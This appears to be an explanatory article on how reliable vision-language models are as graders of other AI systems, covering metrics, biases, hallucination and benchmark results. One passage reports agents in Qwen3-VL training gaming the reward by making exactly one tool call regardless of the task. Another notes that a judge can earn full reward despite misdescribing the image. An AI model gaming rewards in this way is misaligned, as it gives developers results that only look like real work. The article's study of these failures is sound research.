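# Reliability of Vision-Language Models as Judges of Other Systems' Responses

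## What a vision-language judge does and how its reliability is measured

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a "multimodal large language model" (MLLM), is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, charts, documents and video, and also to grade other AI systems. A VLM used for grading is called a judge. It receives a task, another system's response and usually the relevant image, and it returns a verdict on the response. The response may be a one-line answer about a photograph, or it may be a trajectory, which is the record of an agent's run, with its screenshots, actions and written reasoning.

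Human annotators are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic measures use fixed rules to compare a response with a stored answer, which fails on open-ended tasks where many phrasings are right. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how model judges were adopted as a possible way around both limits.

Besides grading responses to benchmark questions, VLM judges are now used to clean benchmarks and filter training data. *DatBench* (2026) used a VLM judge to review the questions that every evaluated model had answered wrongly and remove those it found ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution. The judge removed 335 of the 1,948 chart questions in ChartQAPro. *CameraEditor* (2026), which presents an image-editing system, used a small VLM to score each pair of original and edited images from 0 to 10 on five dimensions, and kept only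 pairs above a minimum on all five in the training set.

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts directly to train another model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of response that earned more. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), part of this reward came from judge models that compared each response with a known correct answer. Errors are especially harmful here because the model in training adapts to whatever earns reward. In the project's early experiments, agents that could make tool calls (requests to run an outside function, such as cropping an image) came to make exactly one call however hard the task was, since one call was enough to collect the rewards for a correct answer and coherent reasoning. The developers had to add another reward for making a suitable number of calls.

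### What goes in and what comes out

Four formats cover nearly all of the work.

| Format | The judge receives | The judge returns | What guessing achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | one response | a number, often 1 to 5 | no correlation with human scores |
| Pairwise comparison | two responses | the better one | 50% |
| Ranking | several responses | an order from best to worst | 25% for naming the best of four |
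| Accept/reject | one response or trajectory | a yes or a no | 50% balanced accuracy (defined below) |

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for VLM judges, tests scoring, pairwise comparison and ranking. It evaluates scores by their correlation with human scores, pairwise choices by how often the judge and human choose the same response, and rankings by the edit distance between the judge's ranking and the human's. Results on one measure cannot be converted into another. In particular, a pairwise verdict does not show whether either response is correct, so a judge can do well on pairs and still be poor at screening out incorrect responses.

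A judge is often little more than a model with a prompt. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) showed each model an image, a question and two candidate answers. They prompted it to weigh correctness, completeness, relevance and the avoidance of unsupported claims, then return the letter of the better answer with a brief reason. Some set-ups also give the judge a reference answer, which is known to be correct, for comparison. Judging without one is called reference-free, and the judge must work out the right answer from the image.

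### Kinds of judge

The judge in that study is a prompted judge, meaning a general-purpose VLM that is prompted to judge but not trained to do so. A reward model is trained to judge, and its verdicts can be used to train another model. One pipeline can use both. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, lists rewards from fixed rules, from a prompted judge with a reference answer, and from a trained reward model for queries that have no reference answer.

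A scoring reward model outputs only a number for each response. Developers usually build one by attaching a small extra layer to a pretrained VLM, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score, and then training on preference pairs: two responses to the same input, with a label for the one that people preferred. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, give the standard loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

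$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input (the image and the question), $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $r(x, y)$ is the score that the model gives to response $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that $y_w$ is the preferred response. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal (a probability of 0.5), 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and anyone who wants accept/reject verdicts has to choose a threshold separately.

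A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and developers often train it by reinforcement learning. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe in which the model reads an input with two responses, then writes an analysis and a choice. It earns 1 point if the output has the required form and 1 more if the choice matches the human label. The usual optimisation method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same comparison and scores each by subtracting the group's mean reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 2, 2, 2 and 1, the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first three each score about +0.58 and the fourth −1.73. Training then makes the first three more likely and the fourth less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from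 an earlier version of itself. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Neither reward checks the analysis itself, so an attempt that misdescribes the image but chooses correctly can still earn both points.

All of these are normally passive judges, which decide from the material they are given. An agentic judge can gather evidence before it decides, for instance by enlarging part of an image or opening a file that an agent claims to have saved.

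### Hallucination in the response and in the judge

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. When a model judges responses, both the responses and its judgment can contain hallucinations. Laskar and colleagues give an example with a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. One response describes the scene correctly, while the other falsely adds that the bench carries the inscription "WATSON BOWL", an error the judge is supposed to catch. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite caught it when the text was in English. With the same material in French, it picked the false response and credited it with identifying the inscription correctly, so the judge's own account of the image was also false.

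The judge could have made the second error by misreading the photograph or by relying on the response's description of it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguished these causes. They took correct responses, changed a visual detail such as a colour or a count, left the reasoning intact, and asked the judge to compare the original with the altered version. Separately, they asked the judge the visual question directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the comparisons. In 14.0% of all comparisons it also failed the direct question, while in 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still did not prefer the true response. The split is approximate, since a model can get a direct question right by luck, but it shows that better perception alone would leave many of these errors in place.

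### Measures of reliability

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches a human label. When the labels record checkable facts, this share is usually called accuracy. Any errors in the labels carry over into the measure. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found many annotator errors in the benchmarks they used and corrected them by hand before testing any judge.

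Both figures should be compared with what guessing would score. In pairwise comparison, guessing scores 50% if the better response appears first as often as second. In accept/reject judging, the baseline depends on the share of responses that are correct. If 90% are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging recall on correct responses and recall on wrong responses. The first is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and the second is the share of wrong responses that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has recalls of 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% regardless of how many responses are correct.

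Cohen's kappa corrects for chance differently:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if judge and human gave out their verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Two judges each grade 100 responses, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong.

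| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong responses rejected | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Raw accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.59 |

Judge 1 accepts nearly everything and has the higher raw accuracy, but it is worse for comparing systems. Suppose one system is right 60% of the time and another 80%, and each judge keeps the recalls in the table. Judge 1 would report 92% and 96%, shrinking the 20-point gap to 4 points, while Judge 2 would report 58% and 74%, a gap of 16 points. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that the reported gap always equals the true gap multiplied by the sum of the judge's two recalls minus one, so they recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy. They object to using kappa for this purpose because it changes with the mix of labels.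 Judge 1's kappa would drop from 0.31 to 0.20 on a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, even though its behaviour would be the same.

Kappa, which is still common, corrects agreement for chance. With two evenly used labels, 91% agreement gives a kappa of 0.82. Zou and colleagues report both figures when they compare GPT-4o with human annotators on which of two answers is more informative. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on text-only benchmarks and warn that 85% agreement on one of them, MT-Bench, amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48. With two evenly used labels, it would be 0.70. The difference between 0.70 and 0.48 probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out and their kappa seems to include.

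Pairwise judges should also be checked for position bias, because some favour the response in a particular position. This is done by running each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response both times. Comparing accuracy between the two orders is a weaker test, because if the better response comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% in both orders and looks unbiased. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of very long video, reports both measures. Accuracy differed by at most 3 points between orders, but even Qwen-3.8-Max, one of the strong judges, chose the same letter both times, and therefore a different response, on 14.8% of pairs.

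Consistency alone is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly across runs while strongly favouring responses in one position. For Qwen 3 8B, the response in the favoured position won about 69% of the time. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, from tests in which VLMs decided whether an agent in a simple grid world had completed its task. In one test, GPT-5.4's verdicts were 100% consistent whether the frames were shown on one sheet or as separate images, but it rejected nearly every run, including 94% of the successful ones.

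Zhang and colleagues pair each success with a failure, made by altering one thing in the simulator and replaying the same actions, and report recall separately for successes and failures. When the judge was given a reference as an aid, GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of successes and rejected 50% of failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 25% and rejected 92%. Their balanced accuracies are close, at about 63% and 58%, but GPT-5.4 errs more often by accepting failures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by rejecting successes, which matters if the verdicts are used as a reward.

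### Ignored, hard to read or missing

These measures show how often a judge is wrong and in which direction, but not why. Which fixes might work depends on the cause, so it is useful to sort errors by where the evidence that settles the question was when the judge gave its verdict.

The judge may have ignored a detail that was in its input. Park and colleagues' 16.4% figure covers such cases, in which the model could report the detail when asked but did not use it when judging. Training or a better procedure might then be enough, since no further information has to be fetched.

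The evidence a judge needed may have been in the input but hard to read. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests models on text presented as images, a VLM filter marked down flawless samples, possibly because the type was small or the layout dense. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of legibility more directly by giving GPT-5.4 the simulator's record of the state instead of pictures. The share of success-failure pairs on which GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right rose from 47% to 77%. A tool that enlarges part of the image or a model with better visual perception could help with such failures.

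The evidence may also have been missing from the judge's input. You and colleagues point to agents whose work changes files, databases or live web pages that the trajectory does not show. Training can improve a passive judge's guess about a file it never sees, but to verify the result, a judge must open the file or a person must add it to the input. This case can be hard to distinguish from the previous one. For example, if software shrinks a screenshot until a digit disappears, the digit is missing from the judge's input even though the original file contains it.

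Each of the following cases therefore raises the question of whether the judge was given the deciding evidence and, if so, whether it could read that evidence.

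## Agreement with human preferences, from the first test in 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Chen and colleagues compared VLM judges with people. They collected 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts, mathematics problems and web pages. Six VLMs produced about 17,000 responses, and six of the researchers graded responses by hand. Eleven models then acted as judges, including GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Most of them wrote an analysis before giving a verdict. Two open model families, LLaVA and CogVLM, gave only a verdict because they could not follow that format.

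| Judge | Scores: correlation with people | Pairs without ties: accuracy | Rankings: edit distance (0 is a perfect match) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 0.304 | 61.5% | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.184 | 64.8% | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 64.4% | 0.486 |

GPT-4V led in all three formats, but only its pairwise verdicts were close to usable, and their agreement with people fell to 63.6% when ties were allowed. Scoring went badly partly because several judges used little of the scale. Gemini gave most responses about 4 out of 5 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2, so its scores did little to identify bad responses. The correlation between GPT-4V's scores and people's also depended heavily on the material. It was 0.645 on charts but only 0.185 on Mind2Web, a dataset of website tasks.

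The results were more favorable in a second test, in which people read the judges' verdicts and said whether they agreed. They accepted 69.9% of GPT-4V's scores and 67.7% of Gemini's, although Gemini's scores correlated far less than GPT-4V's with the scores people had given independently. Approval after the fact is a weak test of a judge, because someone who would have given a response a 3 or a 5 can easily accept a 4.

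### Hallucinations in the first judges' analyses

Annotators also marked hallucinations in the judges' written analyses, and found them most often in ranking, where the judge has to handle several responses at once. Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to prompt the judge through three extra reasoning steps, covering the image and the instruction together, then the image, then the instruction, before the usual analysis. On a set of difficult cases this reduced hallucinations by between 28% and 49%, depending on the format and the step. (All nine reported percentages are multiples of 1/39, so the sample was probably 39 cases.)

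The same prompting reduced hallucination but made the judges agree less with people. GPT-4V's correlation with human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299 on the ten datasets used for this comparison, and its pairwise accuracy fell from 80.6% to 72.8%. Gemini's pairwise accuracy fell from 72.3% to 37.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra steps commit the judge to its own reading of the figure and its own answer to the instruction, and that a mistake in either then carries over into the verdict.

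The other remedy, a "vision expert", gave the judge a detailed written description of the image instead of the image itself. The results are less favourable than the study's summary of them. GPT-4V's scores correlated with people's at 0.435 when it had the description and at 0.299 when it had neither image nor description. But three text-only models, LLaMA-2-70B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, were worse at scoring responses with the description than without it, and Mixtral's pairwise accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 54.3%. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4V's accuracy was 87.8% with the description and 86.8% with no visual information, so the description contributed little to that accuracy.

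### Pairs chosen because judges fail on them

By late 2024, a benchmark of ordinary response pairs could no longer separate the better judges, so Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected difficult pairs for *VL-RewardBench*. They had four small VLMs judge each pair from existing preference datasets three times, in random order, and kept only the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong at least twice.

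Because a pair that every model gets wrong may be either hard or mislabeled, human reviewers checked the pairs. They removed those with wrong labels, differences only in style, poor images or questions that needed specialist knowledge. Only 932 pairs remained: 749 in which one response contains a visual hallucination and 183 general requests. For a third part, on reasoning, the researchers took questions with known answers from MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, two benchmarks of academic and mathematical problems. Commercial models answered the questions, GPT-4o drafted preferences between answers of similar length, and people checked the drafts. This added 318 pairs, which did not go through the small-model filter.

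| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All 1,250 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% |

Several of these judges scored well below the 50% that guessing would achieve, and the filter explains most of that. It chose pairs using the mistakes of four models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, which mostly repeated those mistakes as a judge. Larger models share some of these weaknesses. On pairs drawn at random from the same kinds of task, the Gemini models scored above 95%. Neither that score nor Gemini 1.5 Pro's 67% on the filtered pairs measures its general accuracy, because the random pairs were mostly easy and the filtered pairs were picked for difficulty.

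Li and colleagues concluded that judges fail mainly at perception rather than reasoning. They labelled each filtered pair by the type of error in the rejected response and measured how often judges erred on each type. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs in which a response was wrong about whether an object was present, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of those involving errors in recognising text, a position, a scene or a face. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%.

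This comparison is hard to accept as it stands because the perception pairs had been filtered to keep only failures and the reasoning pairs had not. Among the strongest judges, the difference is small or reversed. GPT-4o erred on 32% of hallucination pairs and 30% of reasoning pairs, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on hallucination than on reasoning. Other benchmarks reverse the order. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested judges on 5,211 expert-labelled pairs from six domains and found most models weak on reasoning and safety; the best two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% overall. VL-RewardBench does establish that judges of 2024 often missed plain visual errors, such as the mention of an object that is not in the picture, but not whether they failed to see that the object was absent or saw this and ignored it, because nobody asked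 them the visual question separately.

### Pairs on which people agree

*Multimodal RewardBench* covers only text responses about images. Its successor extends the test to systems that also produce images. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, built four tasks of 1,000 pairs each:

- Text-to-image: which of two generated images better fits a written prompt.
- Image editing: which edit better follows an instruction while leaving the rest of the picture alone.
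- Interleaved generation: which mixture of text and images, such as an illustrated guide, is better.
- Multimodal reasoning: which response solves a visual problem correctly and with sound reasoning. A response may include sketches that the model drew along the way.

For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues ran nine VLM judges over the candidate pairs in both orders and discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, who did not know which system had produced which response, then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped pairs whose ratings differed by more than four points, pairs whose average rating was near the middle of the scale, and ties. About half of the 5,900 annotated pairs remained, and the annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on those.

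The reasoning labels are based on correctness and sound reasoning, which are firmer criteria than preference. Three annotators checked responses individually. The better response in a pair had to have a correct answer and reasoning in which all three found no major error. The worse one had either a wrong answer or a correct answer reached by reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
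| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

Qwen3-VL-32B was the best open model. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks had used as their standard judge, was barely better than guessing on reasoning. Hu and colleagues advise against using it to evaluate frontier models. Reasoning was the weakest task for every judge in the table except Gemini 3 Pro, for which it was the strongest.

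The available scores show modest progress since then. Wizwand's *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I*, a listing of results collected from papers, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.1% on the text-to-image task in May 2026, less than a point above Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.9% when combined with a method listed as ARR. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) describes a small model trained for judging that averaged 77.0% over all four tasks in March 2026.

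Some of the remaining errors follow a pattern. In reasoning-task pairs with one text-only response and one containing images, GPT-5 picked the better response 88.2% of the time when that response contained images, but 38.9% of the time when it was text only. The gap between the two rates was 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro.

When GPT-5 compared two text responses, one correct and one incorrect, it chose the correct one in 80% of cases. When only the incorrect response included a picture, it chose the correct one in 40%. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the size of the drop suggests that the picture often swayed GPT-5 even when it could otherwise have identified the correct answer.

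Taking a majority vote over several of a judge's answers barely helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 71.3% with one vote to 72.5% with nine, the largest gain that Hu and colleagues found, and the Qwen3-VL models did not improve at all. If each Gemini 2.5 Pro vote had the same 71.3% chance of being right on every pair, independently of the other votes, a majority of nine would have been right about 92% of the time. So most of its errors recur when it judges the same pair again. Li and colleagues had also found little benefit with older models, as GPT-4o gained about two points from voting and Qwen2-VL-72B lost nearly two.

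### Planted errors in help for blind users

A judge's preference between two whole responses does not show which errors it noticed. One way to find out is to make a good response worse in a known way and ask the judge what is wrong. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI systems that describe the surroundings to blind and visually impaired people, who often cannot check the description themselves. It uses questions about 10,595 short video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects.

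Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one or two errors into each reference answer, following written definitions of 12 error types. About five types concern what the image shows or implies: a wrong object or attribute, a wrong position, misread text or a missed detail, omitted evidence, and conclusions the image does not support. Others concern safety, usefulness, contradictions and length. Two researchers checked 200 of the altered answers and found the intended error in 94.8% of them.

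Each judge saw the images, the question and the altered answer, and could name up to two error types. When an answer had one planted error, the verdict counted as correct if either guess matched it. Picking two of the 12 types at random would succeed 16.7% of the time. In a separate test, the judge compared an altered answer with the original, once in each order.

| Judge | Names the planted error | Prefers the original in both orders |
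| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 27.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9% | 22.7% |

Three types of error remained difficult even for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6: omitted evidence, internal contradiction, and failure to ask for a better picture when the scene is unclear. Omission is probably the most important of these for a visual judge. In one example, the altered answer leaves out a seating area and declares the path safe. An omission leaves the judge no statement to compare with the image, so it has to survey the scene, decide what the user needed to know and notice that the answer does not mention it. A judge that works through the response sentence by sentence could verify every sentence and still approve an answer that leads the user into the chairs.

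A judge does not need the image to find a contradiction. In one altered answer, for example, something closes and then "opens again". Strong judges still often overlooked such errors, and better visual perception would not fix this because the evidence is in the text.

The 52.6% somewhat understates how many errors GPT-5.4 detected, because the categories overlap. A missed obstacle could count as omitted evidence, a missed detail or a missing safety warning, and a judge that detected the error but chose the wrong label got no credit. In the paired test, which avoids this difficulty, GPT-5.4 still failed to choose the undamaged answer consistently in about a third of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B scored close to the 25% expected from random choices, and in half of the pairs it chose whichever answer came second.

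GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2% of cases, whichever came first. Zhao and colleagues treat this as self-preference. The figure would overstate the bias if some of GPT-5.4's answers were better than the references, which is quite possible for such a strong model.

They then tried to improve the judges in two ways. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 labelled examples barely changed its accuracy, which went from 23.65% to 23.90% on indoor scenes. The other approach left the model unchanged but had it follow a fixed procedure. Separate tools detect objects, estimate depth and track movement, and the judge then uses their output to check for perception, reasoning and safety errors in turn. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points across the three kinds of clip, and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 3.2 to 6.4.

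The tools were not enough by themselves. In a smaller test with Qwen3-VL-8B, the full procedure scored 29.8%, the procedure without tools 25.9%, and the tools without the procedure 21.1%. The tools work on the clip the judge already has, so they can only make the evidence in it easier to read, and the judge apparently also needed guidance in examining it. The full procedure takes five to nine times as long as a plain verdict. The training result comes from only 10,000 examples and one 8-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence against training in general.

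### What a preference label can certify

A preference label gives less information than a planted error, where someone knows exactly what is wrong with the response. In the three generation tasks of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the label means that at least two of three people preferred one output to another without knowing where either came from. As with any pairwise verdict, the preferred image may still be unfaithful to the prompt. Agreement with the label also doesn't show that the judge had good reasons for its choice. A judge that picks the brighter image will agree with a human who checked the number of objects whenever the brighter image also has the right number. The reasoning labels support a stronger conclusion, because annotators verified both the answer and the argument.

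Disagreement among annotators limits how high a judge can score. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one image and 30% the other. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. Measured against the majority of a large group, the same judge would score 100%. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many people's preferences determined each label.

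Where there is a correct answer and annotators merely make mistakes, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the judge's true accuracy and $e$ the share of wrong labels. If the judge's errors have nothing to do with the annotators' errors, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

because the judge scores a point when both are right and also when both are wrong. A perfect judge ($a = 1$) scores only $1-e$.

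In VL-RewardBench, pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.70 on a sample of 100 items, with a range from 0.56 to 0.90. A kappa of 0.70 means 85% agreement if both labels are used equally often. If the annotators are equally reliable and err independently, each is wrong about 8% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with one of them on about 92% of items. At a kappa of 0.56, it would agree on about 87%. The final labels should be more accurate than a single annotator's, since two further reviewers checked them and the group discussed disagreements. GPT-4o scored 65.8%, far below even the 87%.

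The same is true of Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%, given that annotators agreed on 95.6% of the generation pairs. But agreement was that high because Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which people were divided or undecided, and such pairs are common in fresh material. They also removed pairs that were easy for nearly all machine judges. The first filter makes the test easier than everyday use and the second makes it harder, so 76% is a good basis for comparing judges but a poor estimate of how often Gemini 3 Pro would agree with people elsewhere.

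The evidence conflicts on whether judges with higher scores are more useful. Judges are commonly used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses and the judge picks one. With six judges, Li and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between accuracy on VL-RewardBench and the improvement from selection on MMMU-Pro. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 with seven judges on four other benchmarks. When GPT-5 selected among eight attempts, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, rose from 32% to 45%. Both studies compared prompted judges that differed widely in general ability, and that difference alone could produce such correlations.

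Benchmark scores did not reliably match performance on hallucinations in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which compared reward models built on the same VLM. The researchers trained small scoring layers to prefer a real caption to a copy with an altered fact, such as a red fence turned blue. Two layers trained on separate halves of the altered captions had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. The researchers then retrained a layer on the caption-writing model's mistakes, which automatic checks had labelled. When used to select captions, the retrained layer cut hallucinated objects by 5.1 points on a standard measure, but it scored lower on every reward benchmark than the layer it replaced.

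## Grading answers when the correct answer is supplied

In the preference tests, judges had to decide which response was better without a reference answer. A judge given a reference answer compares two pieces of text, the response and the reference, and may not need the image.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) uses this method to grade answers to 522 questions about what a photograph or video implies but does not directly show. The judge receives the question, a reference answer written by a person, the model's answer and a rubric listing the facts the answer must state. Most rubrics list only one fact. The judge never sees the photograph or video and is prompted to treat the reference as correct. One question asks whether the chains between some horses and a plough are bearing the plough's drag. GPT-6 Astra answered that the chains hang slack, while the reference describes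 them as taut. The judge only has to notice that "slack" contradicts "taut", whereas without the reference it would have to work out the answer from the photograph itself.

A model can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself, because comparing two texts is much easier than answering the question. Claude Opus 5, the benchmark's main judge, answers only 30.5% of the questions correctly. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) tests how well audio models remember long spoken conversations. Its judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 54.9% of the answerable questions correctly when it heard the shortest version of each conversation, and only 28.6% of those about background sounds. Both teams withhold the original material during grading so that the judge cannot substitute its own reading of the evidence for the reference answer.

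### Why VisionThink used a text-only judge

*VisionThink* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) used a reference-based judge to train a VLM by reinforcement learning, because fixed rules misgrade even short answers. One question in ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, asks for a percentage, and the reference answer is 47. The usual scoring program converts "47%" to 0.47 and rejects it, but accepts the wrong answer 46 because it allows numbers within 5% of the reference.

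Yang and colleagues chose a text-only language model as the judge, rather than a VLM with access to the image, because they found that text-only models judged more accurately and hallucinated less. Leaving out the image also made each verdict cheaper. The judge returns only 1 or 0, which they expected to reduce misjudgments further.

They report in a single sentence that a user study of 1,000 cases found no misclassifications. If the cases were a random sample, the judge's error rate is probably below 0.3%. That would be surprisingly low, since the judges in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and *VoxMem* disagree with one another on 2% to 4% of answers. The cases may have been easier, with short answers that leave little to interpret, but they do not describe how the cases were chosen.

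Other developers show the judge the image. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, train an agent that crops images and searches the web. They accept exact matches automatically and send other open-ended answers to Qwen3-VL-Plus, along with the image and the reference answer. The image could help the judge decide whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. If the reference answer is "the bald man in a white shirt" and a model answers "the man nearest the counter", a text-only judge cannot tell whether both describe the same person.

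### Regrading the same answers with different judges

One way to check a judge is to have another judge grade the same answers. Guo and colleagues had judges from three companies grade answers from five models, giving each judge the same prompts, references and rubrics. The table gives the share of answers each judge marked correct.

| Model that answered | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
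| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 50.8% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.7% | 40.8% | 43.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 30.2% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.5% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 25.2% | 27.1% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Each pair of judges agreed on between 96.2% and 97.5% of answers, with kappas above 0.91. GPT-5.6 Terra was the strictest, giving scores that were on average 2.4 points below the mean of the other two.

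Ranking these models in the same order is a fairly easy test for two judges, because most of the models' scores are far apart. Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.3 points under one judge but by only 0.2 under GPT-5.6 Terra. Four of the 25 models on the full leaderboard score between 30.0% and 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Terra was stricter by 1.6 to 3.2 points across the five regraded models, a variation large enough to reorder those four. The comparison therefore supports the large gaps on the leaderboard but provides little evidence for the small ones.

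In a larger check, Sethu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna regrade 11,978 answers from 15 models. Its verdicts matched Gemini 3.7 Flash's on 97.95% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.953. Switching judges hardly changed the ranking but shifted a model's score by 0.86 points on average. At the shortest conversation length, the top three models are within 0.9 points of one another, or about seven questions out of 799, so Sethu and colleagues advise against treating the order of those three as meaningful.

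For part of the benchmark, Sethu and colleagues removed the deciding evidence from the conversation, so the correct response is that the conversation does not settle the question. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 50 responses to these questions that Gemini 3.7 Flash rejected. In 32 of the 50, the model being judged had instead claimed an inability, such as having no access to previous conversations. The rubric explicitly rules this out, so these disagreements arose because GPT-5.6 Luna failed to apply the evidence and instruction it had.

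### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

When two judges give opposite accept/reject verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. If $d$ is the share of answers on which they disagree and $s$ the share on which both are wrong, then

$$\text{average error rate of the two judges} = s + \frac{d}{2}$$

Regrading measures $d$ but not $s$, so it can only set a lower limit on the judges' average error rate. In *VoxMem*, $d$ is 2.05%, so that error rate is at least 1.0%.

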